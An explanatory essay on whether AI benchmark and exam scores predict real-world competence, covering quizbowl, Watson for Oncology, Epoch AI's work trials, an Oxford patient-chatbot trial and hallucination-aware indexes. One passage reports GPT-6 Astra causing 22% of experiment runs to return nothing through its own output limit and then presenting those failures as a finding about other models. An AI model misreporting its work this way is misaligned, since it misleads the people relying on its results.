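In an invented example with two skills, working out indirect clues and recalling historical events, a person has skills of 2 and 0, and a machine has skills of 0 and 3. The difficulty is 1 for indirect clues and 0 for history. If a question depends 80% on indirect clues, the person's total is 0.8 × (2 − 1) + 0.2 × (0 − 0) = 0.8, which gives a 69% chance of answering correctly. The machine's total is 0.8 × (0 − 1) + 0.2 × (3 − 0) = −0.2, which gives a 45% chance. If the question instead depends 80% on history, the person's chance is 55% and the machine's is 90%. Which of them scores higher therefore depends on the choice of questions, even though their skills stay the same.

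The real data showed a similar pattern. People did better on questions that describe a character or plot indirectly without naming anyone. GPT-4 Turbo and other large models did better on questions about historical events, such as one about a man killed by a crossbow bolt while besieging a castle. Both groups did well on science.

These results also depended on how many people the models were compared with. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so Gor and colleagues combined many of them into artificial players of 5, 10 or 15 people who decided by majority vote. GPT-4 Turbo matched individual players even on some of the hard indirect questions. But the questions had been public since 2011, and the models may have seen them in training, which could make the comparison too favorable to them.

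Newer systems have largely reversed the 2019 result. Carroll reports that QANTA correctly answered 70% of a recent set of quizbowl questions, while people answered about 55%. In a demonstration match against three former doctoral students of its developer, Jordan Boyd-Graber, QANTA led by 475 points to 185. Boyd-Graber says the computer is now more accurate than even good players.

A quizbowl player needs more than accuracy. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports two tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents. People were wrong on 20.0% of their buzzes and agents on 29.4%, even though teams could silence an agent that was doing badly. A correct buzz earned ten points and a wrong one usually lost five. If every wrong buzz had lost five, people would have averaged 7.0 points per buzz and agents 5.6. In one game, after a clue about a large-headed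 man with a multicoloured top hat, an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's teammates immediately asked to silence it.

The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind the best current ones. The question writers also looked for topics that give machines or people trouble, so the error rates don't describe ordinary quiz questions. People and agents together did better than either alone. In 5.5% of cases, a team reached the right answer when none of its people or agents had started with it. For someone deciding whether to use such a system, comparing people who use it with people who don't may be more useful than comparing people with machines.

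### Whether to match the conditions

Since so much depends on the conditions, testers should at least report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, says developers should publish how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications and how testers recruited them. Developers should also describe the testing conditions, including what resources people could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI's. Those without a human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models.

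FutureHouse's account of its nine researchers covers most of this list. The sentence reporting MMLU's crowd-worker score of 34.5% omits how many people took part, how long they had and what they earned. Readers can't tell whether the workers tried hard, yet for years people cited the figure as the score of an ordinary human.

Other researchers go further and recommend making the conditions as similar as possible. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) uses a distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, how well someone shows that ability on a particular occasion. A person who misreads the instructions may fail a task they could easily do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes comparisons in which people received instructions and practice trials while models got neither, so a difference in scores could come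 from the preparation. Giving both sides the same instructions and examples is an easy fix.

It is harder to say whether testers should also match memory, speed and access to text. Much of a machine's usefulness comes from its ability to search millions of pages, and a test that removes this ability may hide that advantage. Turing asked for "fair play for machines", and *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) interprets this as a request to judge machines by different standards from people. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) makes the related point that a model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if people use a different procedure.

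This second argument is sound, but it doesn't settle which resources a test should allow. It applies to a model that has learned a general method, not to one that has stored the answers. It also doesn't show that a machine's score means the same as a person's. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that it does not, because human tests are calibrated on human populations. In their view, even perfectly matched conditions would not justify treating a model's exam result as a measure of a human trait, and they recommend new tests designed for AI.

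*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan and Togelius, 2019) concludes that no comparison between people and machines can be completely fair, even in games, where the rules are fixed. That seems right if "fair" means equal in every respect, since a model has no equivalent of a night's sleep and a person has no equivalent of a datastore. But a comparison can be fair for a particular purpose. A hospital choosing between a specialist and a search agent should let each use whatever they would have at work, and should report the time and cost instead of equalising them. Someone who wants to know whether a model remembers more than people do should test both without web access.

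FutureHouse used PaperQA2 to extract about 3,200 claims from 93 biology papers and check them against the rest of the scientific literature. The system found an average of 2.3 contradictions per paper, and specialists agreed with 70% of a sample of them. In a matched test, specialists and the system judged the same claims from the same 15 passages. The specialists agreed with one another on 75.5% of the claims but with the system on only 60.4%, so the system was a less reliable judge than another specialist would have been. But Skarlinski and colleagues point out that people can't feasibly check claims on the scale of the 93-paper study, and the matched test didn't measure that advantage.

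## Whether knowledge scores predict useful and reliable work

Exam results are useful for judging people because those who know a subject well can usually apply what they know. The best models now do extremely well on these exams, but people disagree about whether high scores also predict competence in a system that has stored vast amounts of text or can search it. Some point out that models with high knowledge scores tend to be good at most other things too. Others reply that machines don't learn the way people do, so a model may have the knowledge without the skill.

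Psychologists have long faced this problem because they have to infer qualities such as intelligence from tests. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what people say it measures, so it depends on the claim as well as the test. If a model answers "oleandrin", that is good evidence that it can name plant poisons, but much weaker evidence that it could treat a patient.

### How well test makers support their claims

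In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models with this question in mind. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and picked out 2,189 that mentioned both language models and benchmarks, the usual name for such tests. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then read those, kept 445 and recorded how each test worked.

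For each test, the reviewers separated the ability being tested, the task that stands in for it, the scoring method and the conclusion the test's makers drew. Errors can occur at each step from ability to conclusion. In GSM8K, a well-known test, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the key.

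Almost every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined the ability they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. About 38% took questions from human exams or other existing sources, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Just over half offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31% compared their test with a more realistic setting, the comparison that matters most for predicting work.

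Exams designed for people can be misleading when given to models. Students take AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

The review covers papers only up to 2024, and its judgements are somewhat subjective. Agreement between two readers of the same paper averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also grades what papers report, and a test may predict work well even if its makers never checked. Finding out requires comparing systems' test scores with how well they do the work.

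### Watson in cancer care

After Watson's quiz victory, IBM began selling the name and some of the technology to hospitals, which allowed an early comparison between quiz performance and practical usefulness. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on one version, according to a University of Texas audit, and shelved it before doctors had used it to treat patients. IBM developed another version, Watson for Oncology, with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and sold it to hospitals in several countries.

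In 2018, the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described some of this system's recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. In one invented test case, the patient was already bleeding badly, and the system suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding.

A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short answer that somebody has almost certainly written down, whereas the right treatment for a cancer patient depends on a messy medical record, and good doctors may disagree about it. According to STAT, Watson for Oncology also learned from a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records. Its failure is weak evidence about the Watson that played *Jeopardy!*, because the two systems had the same name but largely different designs. Still, the quiz result gave people little reason to expect medical competence, though many took it as one.

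### Real tasks at a research group

Current models are far more capable than Watson, but even the highest-scoring ones can fall short at ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines the results of many tests. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

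Epoch had run a similar trial in October with an earlier set of models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research project design. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

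In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders checked the models' output against a list of requirements for each task. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. Models did better at clearly defined tasks such as programming and data analysis than at work that called for judgement.

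A model can have relevant knowledge and still fail to apply it. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a main finding about what the other models could do. It could almost certainly have explained what an output limit does in an exam. In the experiment, it needed to suspect that its own limit had caused the odd result, which no exam question would have prompted it to do.

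The trial is demanding. Employees' first drafts often need changes too, and a model that received one round of comments might do much better. Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and now partly automates that step. If tasks leave the trial once a model can do them, the remaining tasks will always make AI look not yet ready. Work that meets 65% of the requirements may also still save an employee time. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports that, in Epoch's polling, people who use AI at work mostly use it for part of a task.

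The capability index still predicted reasonably well which models would do best in the trial. GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the index in October, with Fable 5.1 close behind, and these two also led the trial. Models whose weights anyone can download scored lower on the index and struggled even with the well-defined tasks. The index was much less informative about whether any model was good enough, because a ranking doesn't show what standard the work has to meet.

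Models do even worse on AA-Briefcase, a test of work that draws on scattered emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported that the best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements.

In the 3% figure, a task counts as a failure if the model misses a single requirement. If a task had 20 requirements and a model had an 85% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would complete only about 4% of such tasks perfectly. So a model can do a lot of good work and still complete very few tasks perfectly. Whether that work is useful depends on how easily somebody can find the missing part.

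### Patients who ask a chatbot

At Epoch, the models worked alone, but most people converse with a chatbot, so the result also depends on what they tell it and what they do with the reply. This matters a great deal in medicine. According to *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), 43 million patients in the United States ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month.

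Andrew Bean, who led the review of benchmarks, also led a trial at the University of Oxford with 1,298 people in Britain. Doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone develops symptoms at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

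| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Most of the models' knowledge was lost in the conversation. Some users left out important symptoms, and some did not take up the chatbot's correct suggestions. Neither exam-style medical questions nor conversations in which another AI system played the patient had predicted these failures.

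*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* offers one possible reason. Senior doctors teach trainees in person how to draw out a patient's history, and much of that skill is never recorded digitally. A model can therefore learn from text which condition fits a full list of symptoms without learning how to get that list from a patient. In an exam question, the writer has already selected and ordered the relevant facts.

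The Oxford trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which all date from 2024, so its percentages are a poor guide to chatbots in late 2026, which may well ask better questions. Results also depend on who uses the model. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that clinicians with an assistant built on GPT-4o made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without it. OpenAI had an interest in a good result, but the comparison with the Oxford trial is still useful. With the same exam scores, GPT-4o helped clinicians whose notes it could check but did not help members of the public who had to describe their symptoms to it.

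### Hard questions right and easy ones wrong

Language models sometimes fail at things that almost anyone can do. Examiners can usually assume, without testing, that a person who can answer a graduate physics question can also count the mugs in a photograph, but this assumption is less safe for models.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 prompts, arranged in 136 families of four closely related prompts. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers, who work at Google, ran 18 models on the prompts several times each.

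On a single attempt, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. Given several attempts, they could solve at least one prompt in every family, a group of four versions of the same prompt. But when a family counted only if a model answered all four versions correctly on repeated attempts, the five models' average fell to 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. One of the other models scored only 18.6%, although it could solve nearly every family at least some of the time. The models mostly have the necessary ability but don't use it consistently.

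Small error rates add up in long jobs. A model that gets each of a job's 20 easy steps right 97% of the time will finish without a mistake only 54% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster on particular kinds of prompt, so the actual success rate could be much higher or lower depending on how many of those prompts the job includes.

The test probably makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions. Each family started from a prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. Humanity's Last Exam similarly kept questions that models got wrong. Reviewers also wanted prompts on which a failure would look absurd, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra time to reason helped much less than it did with text. The results show that a user can't assume a model will manage a simple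 task because it has managed a hard one, but they don't mean that a leading model will get one in seven easy questions about oleander wrong.

### What a knowledge score still predicts

Defenders of knowledge scores also have good evidence. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 53 models ranked on 56 tests. A model's rank on a knowledge test often predicted its rank on a reasoning test about as well as it predicted its rank on another knowledge test. If knowledge and reasoning were separate abilities and the tests measured them separately, two knowledge tests should rank models more alike than a knowledge test and a reasoning test do.

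Desai and colleagues then looked at individual answers. For each pair of tests, they fitted one statistical model that gave each language model a single ability and another that gave it a separate ability for each test. They used both to predict whether held-back answers were right. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was rated more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one.

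Allowing for separate abilities improved this measure by only 0.011 when one test was about knowledge and the other about reasoning, and by 0.016 when both were about reasoning. The improvement was 0.062 when one test measured whether models refuse harmful requests and the other whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. As far as these tests can show, language models that do better on knowledge also tend to do better on reasoning. One likely reason is that a bigger model with more and better training improves at nearly everything, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single general ability may drive much of the pattern.

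This is a good reason to use knowledge scores, which are cheap to obtain and easy to mark. But all 56 tests consist of a single prompt and a single reply, so they can't show whether knowledge predicts success in work that takes hours. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, those with the same scoring method tended to produce more similar rankings than those on the same subject. A multiple-choice score may therefore predict results on another multiple-choice exam better than it predicts the quality of a written report.

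The correlation is also less useful for choosing among the best models. Desai and colleagues included models with as few as half a billion parameters and as many as 685 billion, and almost any test will separate the smallest from the largest. Suppose two abilities have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, and the leading models' scores on one of them are only a fifth as spread out as the scores of all models. Under standard assumptions, the correlation among the leading models drops to about 0.38. A buyer deciding between two top models would learn fairly little about one ability from the other.

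Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering tests alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A company choosing a model for programming by the overall index would have picked the one that scored lower on software engineering.

Retrieval can eliminate the correlation between knowledge scores and general ability. When Fang and colleagues let the small Llama 3.1 8B read retrieved passages, its SimpleQA score rose from almost nothing to 74%, but its GPQA score rose only slightly. A closed-book score of 74% on SimpleQA would suggest an exceptionally capable model. Knowledge scores are therefore a better sign of general ability when models work without outside sources, and comparisons that mix open-book and closed-book scores can be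 badly misleading.

Some experienced users think the best models are now good enough that these distinctions matter less. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. This definition leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many. He finds that the model is still much worse than people at parts of many tasks, though he no longer attributes this to simple errors or invented facts. That may be true of the work he gave it, but measurements of other leading models still find many simple errors and invented facts.

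### How evaluators have responded

Some test makers now measure false answers separately from correct ones. Artificial Analysis does this in AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions that models answer without tools. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers incorrectly instead of declining to answer.

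Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right, so an ordinary exam would give them the same score. One answers 36 of the other 40 incorrectly and declines 4, so its hallucination rate is 36/40, or 90%. The second gives 8 wrong answers and declines 32, so its rate is 20%.

A model can score well on accuracy and badly on hallucination. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, yet Artificial Analysis measured its hallucination rate at 59%. That rate covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly, so if its accuracy were 60%, for example, about 24% of its responses would be false. The test also forbids searching, and a search tool could supply many of the missing facts. But when GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't know something, it guesses more often than not, and its accuracy score doesn't show this.

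According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the company's overall index, and avoiding false answers counts for 5%. These weights discourage careless guessing. By a rough calculation, a model that gets 60% of the questions right, gets 20% wrong and declines the rest would raise its index score by answering one more question only if the answer had at least a 77% chance of being right.

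The rest of the index now relies far less on exams. Its legacy list of tests that no longer count includes MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam. The October 2026 version weights four areas equally: office work, programming, science, and general knowledge and reasoning.

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Leader in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Complete projects from scattered office files | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
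| AutomationBench-AA | Automate tasks in business software | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions from a long document | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Write code changes that a project would accept | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carry out tasks on a computer's command line | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research tasks in the same way | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
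| CritPt v2, hard questions | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall facts and avoid false answers | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer expert questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Tests in which models use tools make up 70% of the total. Correct recall of facts makes up only about 15%, counting the accuracy score from AA-Omniscience and the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond.

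The October results partly support both sides of the dispute. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, far below Claude Opus 5.5's 68%, but it led every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Its knowledge score would have been a very poor predictor of that result. On Terminal-Bench-Science, however, Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%, a gap similar to the one between Kimi and Claude on HLE-Diamond. Knowledge scores therefore seem to predict some kinds of work much better than others.

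How well a model uses its knowledge also depends on how long it works. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost about ten times as much per task. Both settings presumably used the same weights, and so the same stored knowledge.

A buyer relying on a single index can still miss what they need to know, however carefully its makers choose the tests, because the weights reflect the makers' judgement about which work matters. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the new model gained five points on the index but none on the company's separate index for coding agents. A software firm that looked only at the first index would have expected an improvement in its programmers' work that the coding index did not support.
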